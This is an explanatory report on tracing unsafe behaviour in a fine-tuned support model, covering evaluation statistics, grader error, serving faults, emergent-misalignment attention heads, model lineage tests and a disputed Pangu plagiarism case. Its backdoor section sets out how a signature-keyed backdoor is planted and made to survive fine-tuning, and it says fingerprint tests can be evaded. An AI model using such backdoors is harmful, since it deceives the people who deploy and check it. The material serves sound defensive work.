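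Larger networks can differ internally too. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang and Rajan (2026) analysed thousands of recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. They found that networks could perform a memory or decision-making task equally well with very different internal solutions. Language models may vary less or more, but an investigator shouldn't assume that an explanation of one model's internals applies to another model with the same scores.

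Suppose the appliance firm fine-tunes the parent twice on the same transcripts, in a different random order each time. Both models might answer ordinary support questions equally well, but one might recommend bypassing the cut-out more often. Chance would then be part of the cause, along with the transcripts. Underspecification also makes a repair harder to confirm. If the firm deletes 500 suspicious transcripts, retrains once and sees the unsafe advice disappear, it might have seen the same improvement without deleting anything. It can only rule this out by measuring how much the rate of unsafe advice varies between runs on identical data.

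### Undisclosed training details

Some of the difficulty comes from missing training records, which the parent model's developer could publish, and not from the complexity of the network. The firm knows the parent's architecture, because anyone who downloads open weights needs it to run them, whereas users of a closed commercial service may not know even the architecture. But the firm lacks the record of how the parent was trained, down to the order of the data and the reward settings.

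A useful disclosure would have to be very detailed. Sculley and colleagues observe that a mature system can have far more lines of configuration than of ordinary code, and that any of those configuration lines may contain a mistake. In one of their examples, a system logged an input incorrectly for three days. Even full access doesn't guarantee a quick answer, as OpenAI's long search for the source of the goblins showed.

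### How much the number of parameters matters

Even very small networks can be hard to explain, which suggests that size is not the main obstacle. *AlgZoo* (2026), from the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest that ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They have not fully understood the next largest on which they spent substantial effort, which has 432.

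The 432-parameter network takes ten numbers and outputs the position of the second largest, with 95.3% accuracy. ARC worked out what several of its 16 neurons do. One approximately tracks the largest number up to two steps earlier. The researchers also built a 22-neuron network by hand that uses the same idea and reaches 99% accuracy. But most of the remaining neurons in the original are densely connected to one another, and the researchers could not match them to neurons in their own version. A reader who studied the network reported in the comments under *AlgZoo* that disabling almost any neuron greatly reduced its accuracy.

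ARC's standard for explaining a network is much stricter than a fault investigation requires. It involves estimating the network's accuracy by reasoning from the weights, instead of just running it on examples. The researchers did this for a network with 10 parameters and calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000. The appliance firm only needs to know why one kind of answer became more common, which can have a simple explanation even in a large model.

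Refusal is the best-known case. Researchers have found a direction in language models' activations that makes a model more likely to refuse a request when added and less likely when removed. Barez and colleagues caution that such a direction may not be the only way the model represents refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this caution, since it found distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, although they had a common core.

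*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) covers a case closer to the appliance firm's. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on harmful examples from one narrow field makes it behave badly in unrelated fields. Haseeb and Tahir trained three adapters for the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and bad recommendations about extreme sports. For each fine-tuned model, they recorded the activations for misaligned and acceptable answers to 50 prompts, and took the average difference between the two as a direction associated with misalignment.

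They then examined 368 attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to another. They copied each head's output from the fine-tuned model into the parent and measured how far this moved the parent's activations along the direction. Three heads were among the five with the largest effect in all three models. Finally, they replaced the outputs of each fine-tuned model's top five heads with the parent's. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

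| Training data | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Risky financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The adapters altered attention and other components throughout the network, yet five heads accounted for a large part of the misbehaviour. The test used only nine prompts, and between 11% and 23% of the answers remained misaligned. A head's output also depends on all the layers before it, so the experiment shows which components carry the misbehaviour but not necessarily where training introduced it. Because all three models had the same parent, the overlap between their heads may depend on that parent.

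Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to whether an investigation will succeed. A larger model takes more work to investigate, but it also matters whether the behaviour depends on a few components, how complete an explanation the investigator needs, and whether there is a parent model for comparison. The firm has the parent model's weights, so it is better placed than somebody with a smaller model of unknown origin. Barez and colleagues note that even when the components behind a behaviour have been found, changing them may fail to control it reliably, and a change that works in one model may not work in another.

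### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves mathematically that one kind of fault, a planted backdoor, can be infeasible to detect. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company can plant a backdoor and keep a secret key that lets it reverse the classifier's decision on any application by making a tiny change, perhaps to the last digits of the requested amount. It could then sell approvals to applicants, while the bank's accuracy tests would show nothing unusual.

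The proof compares an honestly trained classifier $h$ with a backdoored one $\tilde{h}$. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test $D$, the difference

$$\left|\Pr[D(h) = 1] - \Pr[D(\tilde{h}) = 1]\right|$$

is negligible, where $D = 1$ means that the test reports a backdoor. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A black-box test can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. A white-box test can also examine the weights.

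The black-box construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature, but anyone can check one with a public key. The attacker adds a signature checker to the classifier and treats part of each input as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the checker sets the output. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ. The proof assumes that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) exist, as does most modern cryptography. The construction does not hide the checker from someone who reads the network, so an investigator might notice it and still be unable to activate it.

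The white-box result is stronger but covers far fewer models. Its main example is a network with one hidden layer:

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sign}\left(\sum_{i} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)\right).$$

An honest trainer draws the numbers $g_i$ and $b_i$ at random and trains only the output weights $w_i$. The attacker draws them from a distribution that looks random but contains a hidden pattern. Adding the secret key to an input shifts every cosine by about half a period, which flips its sign and so reverses the classifier's decision. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient test can detect the pattern from the weights, even if it also has the training data and the supposedly random numbers. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are infeasible to solve. Encryption methods designed to withstand quantum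 computers depend on similar problems. The paper gives a comparable result for a second kind of one-layer network under a different assumption.

| | Black-box result | White-box result |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer |
| What the tester can see | Outputs only | Weights, training data and random numbers |
| Cryptographic assumption | One-way functions exist | Lattice problems are hard, or sparse PCA (finding a faint pattern in noisy data) is hard |
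| After someone sees a triggered input | They still cannot produce new ones | They can trigger the backdoor on any input |

This does not mean that every real fault is untraceable. The proof concerns a backdoor that an attacker hides behind a secret key, and the inputs that trigger it must be extremely rare in ordinary data. The appliance firm's model gives unsafe advice on 12% of its test prompts, so the firm can easily reproduce the fault, and no secret key hides its cause. The white-box proof also does not cover large language models, because their developers train all the layers. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training.

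The signature-based backdoor can survive fine-tuning. The same paper shows how to rebuild any network so that its outputs stay the same but further training by the usual method changes nothing. The firm would notice if its entire parent model were protected this way, because fine-tuning would have no effect, but protecting only the signature checker would be much less conspicuous. A clean test result therefore can't prove that a model from an untrusted source has no backdoor, although practical tests can still find many that attackers have hidden less carefully.

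Attackers who can only tamper with training data have fewer options. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who teaches a model a secret trigger rule through labelled examples, some with the trigger and some without. If this training works, a defender with as many labelled examples could repeat it and recover a working copy of the rule. If the rule were too hard for any efficient method to learn, the attacker's training would fail too. In Kaneko's experiments on language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, both the attack and the reconstruction succeeded with an easy rule and stayed at chance level with a cryptographically hard one.

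The argument assumes that the defender already has representative examples of triggered inputs, and obtaining them may be the hardest part in practice. It also excludes attackers who choose the weights or the training randomness. The publisher of the parent model had that control, although someone who inserts doctored conversations into the appliance firm's transcripts normally does not.

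## Confirming and measuring the behaviour

The appliance firm's investigation would probably start with a customer's complaint that the support assistant explained how to bypass the safety cut-out on a heater. One conversation is weak evidence about the weights. The parent model might have given the same answer, or the software might have pasted an old repair guide into the prompt. The firm's figures of 12% and 2% are useful only if someone else could repeat the measurement and get roughly the same numbers.

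### Turning the complaint into a test

The firm needs a written definition of the behaviour that two people would apply in the same way. "Unsafe advice" is too vague. "The answer explains how to disable a safety device, or tells the customer that running the appliance without one is acceptable" is better, but the firm still needs to decide how to classify borderline cases, such as an answer that explains the bypass and then warns against it, before anyone sees the results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) sets out an unusually thorough protocol for comparing a model with its fine-tuned versions, in which every reply goes into one of a few fixed categories. In the test of self-interest, a reply can seek extra resources, decline them or hedge, and only declining counts as aligned.

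The firm also needs a rule for scoring missing answers. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can reason at length before it answers. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the fine-tuned versions at least once used up their token limit without answering, which the unmodified model almost never did. If the firm counted a missing answer as safe, a damaged model would appear cautious.

The prompts should cover what customers ask about and then stay fixed. Complaints can suggest topics, but the firm shouldn't choose prompts because the fine-tuned model failed on them. Suppose two models are identical, and each gives an unsafe answer to any prompt 5% of the time. The firm runs one of them on 1,000 prompts, keeps the 50 or so that produced unsafe answers, and gives those to the other model, which fails on two or three. The first model then appears to fail 100% of the time and the second 5%,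 although they are identical. Rerunning the first model on the same 50 prompts would expose the mistake, because it too would fail on only two or three. Milder selection also inflates results. Kaplan chose self-interest for closer study after a preliminary run showed a drop of about 18 percentage points in aligned answers. On newly written questions, the drop was 12 points.

Each model should answer each prompt several times, because language models normally pick tokens at random, favouring those with higher scores. A setting called temperature controls how strongly they favour high-scoring tokens, and at temperature zero the model always takes the token with the highest score. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four models on 876 harmful requests under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed (the number that fixes the random choices). Depending on the model, between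 18% and 28% of the requests received different verdicts in different runs, such as a refusal in one and full compliance in another. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the majority verdict 98.7% of the time at temperature zero, but 90.3% at temperature 1.

Testing at temperature zero would remove most of this noise, but Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against it unless that is the setting of interest. A model that gives unsafe advice 12% of the time on every prompt might never give it at temperature zero, because the safe answer is always more likely. The firm should test at the temperature its customers get.

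The parent model then answers the same test questions with the same settings, on the same server. Kaplan also has every model answer the whole set twice and compares the two sets of answers. Both sets come from the same model, so the true difference is zero and any measured difference is noise. On self-interest, 2 of 40 comparisons showed an apparently real difference, as expected with a 5% error rate.

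### Checking the grader

Reading thousands of answers takes too long, so another language model usually grades them. Graders make mistakes, and the firm has to measure how many. If a grader catches a share $t$ of the unsafe answers and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the safe ones, a true rate $p$ produces a measured rate

$$q = tp + f(1 - p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{q - f}{t - f}.$$

If $t$ is 90% and $f$ is 3%, true rates of 12% and 2% appear as 13.4% and 4.7%, so a sixfold difference looks less than threefold. To estimate $t$ and $f$, people label a small sample of answers without knowing which model wrote them or what the grader decided. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develop methods that combine a small human-labelled set with a much larger set labelled only by the grader.

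Errors that a grader makes equally on both models largely cancel out in a comparison, so Kaplan argues that the grader does not have to be perfect. However, fine-tuning often changes a model's style, and the errors may differ between the models if the grader responds to style. The firm's transcripts are brisk, so its fine-tuned model may leave out the polite warnings that the parent adds. If the grader treats a missing warning as a danger sign, it might wrongly flag 10% of the fine-tuned model's safe answers but only 3% of the parent's. Even if both models had a true rate of 2%, the grader would report 11.6% for the fine-tuned model and 4.7% for the parent. Most of the firm's gap could therefore come from the difference in style. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) measures how the error rates of four safety graders change with the style of the text. The firm can check its own grader for this weakness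 by estimating $t$ and $f$ separately for each model.

Published checks give reasons for caution about automatic grading. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) reviewed 63 cases in which automatic scoring suggested that a model's behaviour had changed. A single reviewer judged only 17 of the changes genuine, and many of the others were refusals in different words. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared graders with 6,442 human-verified labels and found them only slightly better than chance on average. Its prompts were designed to defeat a model's safeguards, and ordinary questions about heaters are probably easier to grade. In Kaplan's own check, the grader agreed with reviewers on 96% of the replies that took a clear position, but the sample had only 60 replies. An AI assistant labelled all 60, and a person labelled just 20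 of them.

### Ruling out the surrounding software

A well-measured difference may still come from the software around the model, so the firm should start from the exact setup in which customers saw the fault and change one thing at a time.

| Possible cause | Single change that tests it |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Remove it |
| Chat template (the markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends) | Replace the template in use with the one published with the model |
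| Retrieved documents (text that the software looks up and adds to the prompt) | Turn retrieval off |
| Sampling settings | Restore the temperature that the developer recommends |
| Reasoning mode | Switch it on or off |
| Quantization | Load the unquantized weights |
| Numerical differences between machines | Repeat the test with the same weights on one machine, with arithmetic that does not depend on server load |

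Investigators should make each change to both the fine-tuned model and its parent. Suppose that removing the system prompt lowers the fine-tuned model's rate of the behaviour from 12% to 4%, while the parent's rate stays at 2% with or without it. The system prompt is then part of the cause, but only in combination with the fine-tuned weights.

The firm can easily use the wrong chat template when testing the parent. An instruction-tuned model has learned to answer text with particular markers, so if the firm sends it a bare question, it may continue the question instead of answering it. A grader will find no dangerous advice in that continuation, so the parent will look safer than it is, and the firm will attribute too much of the behaviour to its transcripts. The wrong format could also weaken the parent's refusals and cause the opposite error. The firm can avoid both errors by printing and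 checking the exact tokens each model receives.

The format used in training also affects how often a model complies with harmful requests. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, fine-tuned a small Gemma model on the same harmless instructions with and without chat markers, and tested every version in the chat format. On one benchmark, the original model complied with 16% of harmful requests, compared with 29% after training without the markers and 53% after training with them. On another benchmark, the version trained without markers complied more often (20% against 13%), so the firm can't assume that either format is safer.

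Switching off reasoning produced an even larger shift in Kaplan's study. One version of Qwen3.5-9B was trained on medical answers, 75% of which were subtly harmful. With reasoning on, its self-interest score was within about 1 point of the score for a version trained only on correct answers. With reasoning off, the gap was 30 points, although the weights had not changed. A firm that tested the model only with reasoning on would have missed the problem, but customers using a faster mode without reasoning would have encountered it.

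Kaplan's earlier paper, *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), offers some reassurance about quantization. In two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, storing weights at 4 bits made no detectable difference to the judged quality of answers, while 3 bits lowered it in some domains. But quality is not the same as safety, and rounding can also erase small changes from fine-tuning, so the firm should still run the test.

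Numerical differences arise because computers round the result of every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A busy server processes several requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can reverse their ranking, and the rest of the answer may then change. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a large Qwen model received the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the arithmetic did not depend on the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

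Kadadekar measured whether batch size can change refusals as well as wording. The study took 55 prompts on which small models had received different verdicts at different batch sizes and reran them on one type of server. 22 of the 55 changes recurred with the standard software, and none recurred with arithmetic that did not depend on the batch size. After correction for grading errors, such changes made up about 0.16% of the original test, too few to explain a gap of 10 points.

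The effect can be larger in models that write out long reasoning. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025, *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*) ran the same weights at temperature zero under 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the standard deviation in accuracy was about 9 percentage points for one reasoning model and below 2 points for two models without long reasoning. Using 32-bit arithmetic removed nearly all the variation.

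Outright faults in the serving software can look like a change in the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that degraded answers from its Claude models in August and September 2025. In the worst hour, one fault sent 16% of requests for one model to servers configured for a different purpose. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic's regular evaluations missed the problems, partly because the models often recovered from isolated mistakes. If the appliance firm's gap remains after all these checks, the weights are the likely cause, and experiments that swap the parent or the training data can begin.

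### How many prompts are enough

The necessary number of prompts depends mostly on the size of the difference the firm wants to detect. The usual standard is a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power. If the models are really the same, such a test reports a difference 5% of the time. If they differ by the specified amount, it detects this 80% of the time. For true rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the approximate number of prompts per model is

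$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

The value 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. For rates of 12% and 2%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.1056 + 0.0196) / 0.01, or about 98. *evalci* (2026), a free software library for comparing evaluations, uses the same kind of approximation.

| Rates to tell apart | Prompts per model |
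|---|---|
| 12% and 2% | about 100 |
| 12% and 7% | about 535 |
| 3% and 1% | about 765 |
| 0.9% and 0.4% | about 4,000 |

The firm can therefore confirm its main result in an afternoon, but it would need far more prompts to show that a repair had halved an already low rate. If it compares the models on 20 behaviours, it should expect about one false alarm at the 5% level, which *evalci* can correct for.

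These figures assume that the answers are independent, but repeated answers to one prompt are not. If the firm collects $m$ answers per prompt and their correlation is $r$, the effective number of independent answers is the total divided by $1 + (m-1)r$. With 100 prompts, 10 answers each and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 answers are equivalent to about 180 independent ones. The same applies to different wordings of one question, and Miller found that ignoring such groups can make the calculated margin of error a third of its true size. New prompts therefore help more than extra answers to old ones. Giving both models the same prompts also helps, because comparing them prompt by prompt cancels out some of the variation in difficulty. In an idealised example of Miller's, this cuts the variance by a third.

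A larger test does not remove the chance variation between training runs. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained models several times, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, one version complied with 73% of 440 harmful requests and another with 82%.

The true failure rate is also uncertain when a test finds no failures. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on $p$ of about $3/n$, so 300 trials without a failure are compatible with a true rate of about 1%. If the assistant handles 50,000 repair questions a month, that could mean 500 unsafe answers.

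The same formula shows why random testing is impractical for finding very rare behaviours. If one prompt in a million sets off the behaviour, the firm needs about three million random prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Someone who plants a backdoor can choose a much rarer trigger, so the firm needs other methods to look for backdoors.

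## Establishing which models it descends from

Once the appliance firm has ruled out the software around its model, the weights are the likely cause of the unsafe advice, and the firm needs to know which models they came from. It knows the immediate parent, because it downloaded that model, but it may not know which model the parent's publisher started from. Any earlier stage could have introduced the fault. Other users may have reported the same fault in an ancestor, but the firm can only look for those reports if it knows the ancestor's name.

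### Declared lineage

The quickest evidence is the publisher's own description. On Hugging Face, a publisher can name the base model in the text of the model card and in a machine-readable tag, which can also record how the new model was derived, such as by fine-tuning or quantization. The configuration file lists the architecture, including the number of layers and their width, and sometimes the name of the model that the training program loaded. The firm can also compare the hash of the parent's weight file with those of files from well-known developers. A match shows where the parent's weights came from, but a different hash doesn't rule out descent.

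Most models on Hugging Face don't name a parent. Cisco, which has released a free tool for checking lineage, points out that often nobody verifies what publishers write, so a modified copy of another model can be described as "trained from scratch". The configuration file won't reveal the copying, because Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral all build their models from the same standard parts. A matching tokenizer doesn't prove descent either, since the StableLM and Pythia models share one but neither descends from the other.

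Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, surveyed 50 people who publish language models on Hugging Face (producers) and 95 who use such models in software on GitHub (consumers). Only 27.9% of the producers and 31.4% of the consumers had traced a model's lineage beyond its immediate parent. The respondents could name several obstacles:

| Obstacle | Producers | Consumers |
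|---|---|---|
| Information scattered across Hugging Face, GitHub and papers | 54.0% | 42.1% |
| Base model not documented by its creators | 40.0% | 45.3% |
| Several overlapping adaptations, hard to separate | 36.0% | 24.2% |
| No clear link from a derivative to its parent | 36.0% | 22.1% |
| No standard format for lineage | 34.0% | 27.4% |
| Inconsistent model names | 26.0% | 23.2% |

Secrecy seems to be a minor reason for these gaps. Of the producers who answered, 64.1% said time pressure always or often kept them from documenting a model fully, while 10.3% said the same of proprietary details of the base model. To verify a base model, 60.0% of producers and 40.0% of consumers checked the host's tags and model cards, which are themselves declarations, while only 24.0% and 14.7%, respectively, inspected the weights or audited the model by hand.

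The sample is small and may not be typical. About 7% of the invited producers and 5% of the invited consumers replied, and the researchers recruited some of them from recently active contributors rather than at random. The answers are also self-reported. Some producers must have skipped the lineage question, since 14 out of 50 would be 28.0%, not 27.9%. The margin of error for producers is therefore at least 12 percentage points. The survey supports the claim that tracing is uncommon, but it can't show that consumers do it more often than producers.

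### Output agreement

Researchers have developed tests that don't rely on the publisher's word. In an early attempt, Foley, Rawat and colleagues (*Matching Pairs*, 2023) traced 8 of 10 fine-tuned models to the correct base model. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, 2025) tried their test on more than 600 models, using only the models' outputs. It relies on the observation that fine-tuning usually leaves many of a model's predictions unchanged. The investigator gives two models the same sentence openings, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile", and counts how often both produce the same next token. Openings with an obvious continuation are useless because almost any model would complete them the same way.

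No fixed rate of agreement proves descent, so the investigator also needs control models, which have similar abilities but are definitely not ancestors of the model in question. Suppose the firm suspects that its parent model descends from a well-known model, F. On 1,000 prompts, the parent chooses the same token as F 71% of the time and the same token as the closest control 52% of the time. The standard test for a difference between two proportions gives

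$$z = \frac{0.71 - 0.52}{\sqrt{\dfrac{0.71 \times 0.29}{1000} + \dfrac{0.52 \times 0.48}{1000}}} \approx 8.9.$$

If the true rates were equal, $z$ would exceed 1.64 only 5% of the time, so chance can't explain a value of 8.9. The firm repeats the comparison for every control, with stricter thresholds to account for the number of comparisons. It concludes that the parent descends from F only if $z$ exceeds its threshold in every comparison.

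The formula assumes independent samples, but the firm gives all the models the same prompts. Comparing the results prompt by prompt usually gives a clearer answer, as in the safety tests. For example, if the parent agreed with both F and the control on 450 of the 1,000 prompts, $z$ would be about 11.

But a high $z$ shows only that the parent agrees with F more often than these particular controls do. Models can also agree because they learned from similar text. In Nikolić and colleagues' data, the large and medium versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, agreed on 64% of prompts even though neither descends from the other. The average for pairs of pretrained models was 33%. The controls therefore have to be chosen carefully, and a firm testing a coding model needs other coding models as controls. With only four controls picked at random, precision (the share of reported matches that were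 correct) was 55% on a set of general-purpose models and below 10% on a more varied set.

With the full set of controls and 3,000 prompts per model, the test found 80–90% of the true descendants with 90–95% precision. Using more prompts found more descendants but lowered the precision. The formula suggests that this is because F can pass with a smaller lead when there are more prompts. At around 50% agreement, it needs a lead of about 4 percentage points with 1,000 prompts but only about 2 with 3,000, and a lead that small may just reflect similar training data. Nikolić and colleagues reached similar accuracy with 500 prompts by selecting those on which the candidate models disagreed most.

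Precision rose to nearly 100% when the researchers named a suspected parent in advance. This probably overstates how well the test would work in practice, because their false suspects were mostly random models, whereas a real investigator suspects a model that already resembles the one in question. The largest models in the study had about 4 billion parameters, half as many as the appliance firm's model. The researchers also had to infer some of the "true" relationships from model names and descriptions, so the relationships they tested against have some of the same weaknesses as declared lineage.

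### Weight comparison

An investigator who has both sets of weights can look for inheritance directly. The obvious method is to treat two corresponding matrices as long lists of numbers and calculate their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the lists are proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated. This works well on ordinary descendants, but a publisher can defeat it by reordering the neurons in each layer so that the weights no longer line up with the original's, which doesn't change the model's outputs.

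Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, published in August, avoid this problem by comparing products of matrices. In each layer of a transformer, one matrix, $W_{\text{in}}$, carries the input to a set of neurons, and another, $W_{\text{out}}$, carries their results back to the residual stream. Ignoring the operation between them, the method computes

$$M = W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}, \qquad R = M - \frac{\operatorname{tr}(M)}{d}\,I,$$

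where $d$ is the width of the stream, $\operatorname{tr}(M)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries of $M$, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

Each entry of $M$ is the sum, over all neurons, of one incoming weight times one outgoing weight. If two neurons have incoming weights of 3 and 1 and outgoing weights of 2 and 5, the entry is 3 × 2 + 1 × 5 = 11. Swapping the neurons only reorders the sum, and doubling a neuron's incoming weight while halving its outgoing weight leaves their product the same, so neither changes the entry. The subtraction in $R$ removes a diagonal pattern that training produces in all networks of this kind, even unrelated ones. The final score is the average cosine similarity between the $R$ matrices of matching layers in the two models.

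Thakur and Khoury tested the method on small models with about 30 million parameters, whose ancestry they knew because they had trained them:

| Relation to the original model | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Quantized | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Merged with a LoRA adapter | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Pruned (30–70% of weights set to zero) | 0.937 | 0.855 |
| Distilled student | 0.002 | 0.001 |
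| Independently trained | 0.003 | 0.000 |

They also compared Meta's LLaMA-2-7B with ten public models. Its chat version and Vicuna, another chat model, scored above 0.99. CodeLlama, which Meta made by training LLaMA-2 extensively on code, scored 0.336. Seven independently trained models with the same architecture scored below 0.001. When the researchers shuffled the neurons in descendants from four model families, the scores from their method stayed the same, while ordinary cosine similarity lost more than 93% of its signal.

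The investigator sets the threshold for shared ancestry at the highest score among models known to be independent. This avoids guessing what counts as a high score, but few suitable models exist for any one architecture. With $n$ of them, the chance of a false match is formally at most $1/(n+1)$, or 1 in 8 for the seven in the LLaMA-2 comparison. The gap between 0.336 and 0.001 is more persuasive than that limit.

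The two models must have the same number of layers and the same width, so the method can't compare an 8-billion-parameter model with a larger relative. It also can't show which model came first. If the firm's parent model and F have a high score, F could be the parent model's ancestor, its descendant, or another descendant of the same model. The firm would need release dates or training records to determine which.

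Cisco's tool, the Model Provenance Kit, combines several weight comparisons and omits those that don't apply when two models differ in shape. It comes with fingerprints of about 150 base models, which is useful when the firm has no suspected base model in mind. In Cisco's own evaluation, it misclassified 4 of 111 pairs, all involving drastic changes such as cutting a 12-layer model to 4 layers or rebuilding the vocabulary. But its quick first stage treats models with identical architecture specifications as related, which could be risky given the seven LLaMA-2 lookalikes. Cisco reports that the tool correctly separated one such lookalike from LLaMA-2, so the rule presumably has exceptions. An investigator should still confirm any first-stage match by comparing the weights.

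### Fingerprints checked through an API

When only the owner has the weights of a suspected derivative, outsiders can usually still send it prompts through an API. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this situation, called LLMPrint. For one base model, the investigator builds 300 prompts, each with its own pair of tokens. Each prompt contains a request for a random word, then a string of tokens that looks meaningless. A search procedure adjusts this string until the base model gives one token of the pair a slightly higher probability than the other, and both a much higher probability than any other token. There is no particular reason for an unrelated model to favour the same token in each pair, so the 300 small preferences together form a fingerprint.

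The investigator then counts how many of these preferences the suspected derivative shares and compares that count with the counts for unrelated models. If the API returns token probabilities, each prompt needs only one query. If it returns only text, the investigator sends each prompt about 100 times and records which token appears more often, for a total of 30,000 queries.

Hu and colleagues tested five base models and about 700 variants. Given access to token probabilities, LLMPrint recognised 90–97% of the variants that had undergone further training and 88–96% of the quantized ones, depending on the base model. Given only text, it recognised 87–96% and 81–98%. It wrongly flagged at most 1.5% of unrelated models, while an older method, TRAP, flagged at least half of the models unrelated to Llama 3 8B under the same conditions. The unrelated models used to test LLMPrint all came from other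 base models in the study, so its low error rate may not hold for close relatives, such as successive versions from one developer. Most of the variants it missed had lost much of their general ability. Someone who knows the exact prompts and token pairs can train a model to evade LLMPrint.

The three approaches need different access, and the studies report their false positives in different ways:

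| Test | Suspected ancestor | Possible descendant | Reported false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | Text outputs | Text outputs | 5–10% of reported matches |
| Weight signature | Weights | Weights, with the same depth and width | None in the small-model test or among the seven LLaMA-2 lookalikes |
| LLMPrint | Weights, to build the prompts | Text outputs or token probabilities | 0–1.5% of unrelated models |

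The last column matters when an investigator checks many models. Suppose a developer discovers a flaw in its base model and screens 1,000 public services, 10 of which use a derivative. A test that finds 90% of derivatives and wrongly flags 1.5% of unrelated models would produce 9 correct matches and about 15 false ones. A match is more credible if the appliance firm tests one plausible ancestor of its parent model. The firm can also use the weight signature because it has the necessary files.

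### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro

Huawei released its language model Pangu Pro MoE as open source on 30 June 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. Four days later, somebody using the name HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), which argues that the model descends from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Pangu Pro is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the components, called experts, whereas Qwen2.5-14B is an ordinary dense model. The paper suggests that Huawei "upcycled" Qwen2.5-14B, copying its layers to turn it into a mixture of experts, and then trained it further.

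The evidence was that the weights of the two models had closely similar distributions. According to an Efficient Ops article about the accusation, the claimed average correlation for the attention weights was 0.927. HonestAGI found a similar resemblance in the feed-forward layers, where two of Alibaba's own models, one dense and one a mixture of experts, differed substantially. HonestAGI concluded that coincidence was extremely unlikely and that even training on 13 trillion tokens, the amount Huawei reports, had not erased the inherited pattern. To explain why Pangu Pro has a different tokenizer from Qwen, HonestAGI guessed that Huawei had replaced part of the layer that reads the tokens.

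Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July, stating that its model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The lab also pointed to its own innovations in architecture and said the model was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to Yicai Global, it acknowledged referring to other open-source code and said it had followed the relevant standards. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, although The Decoder found an archived copy.

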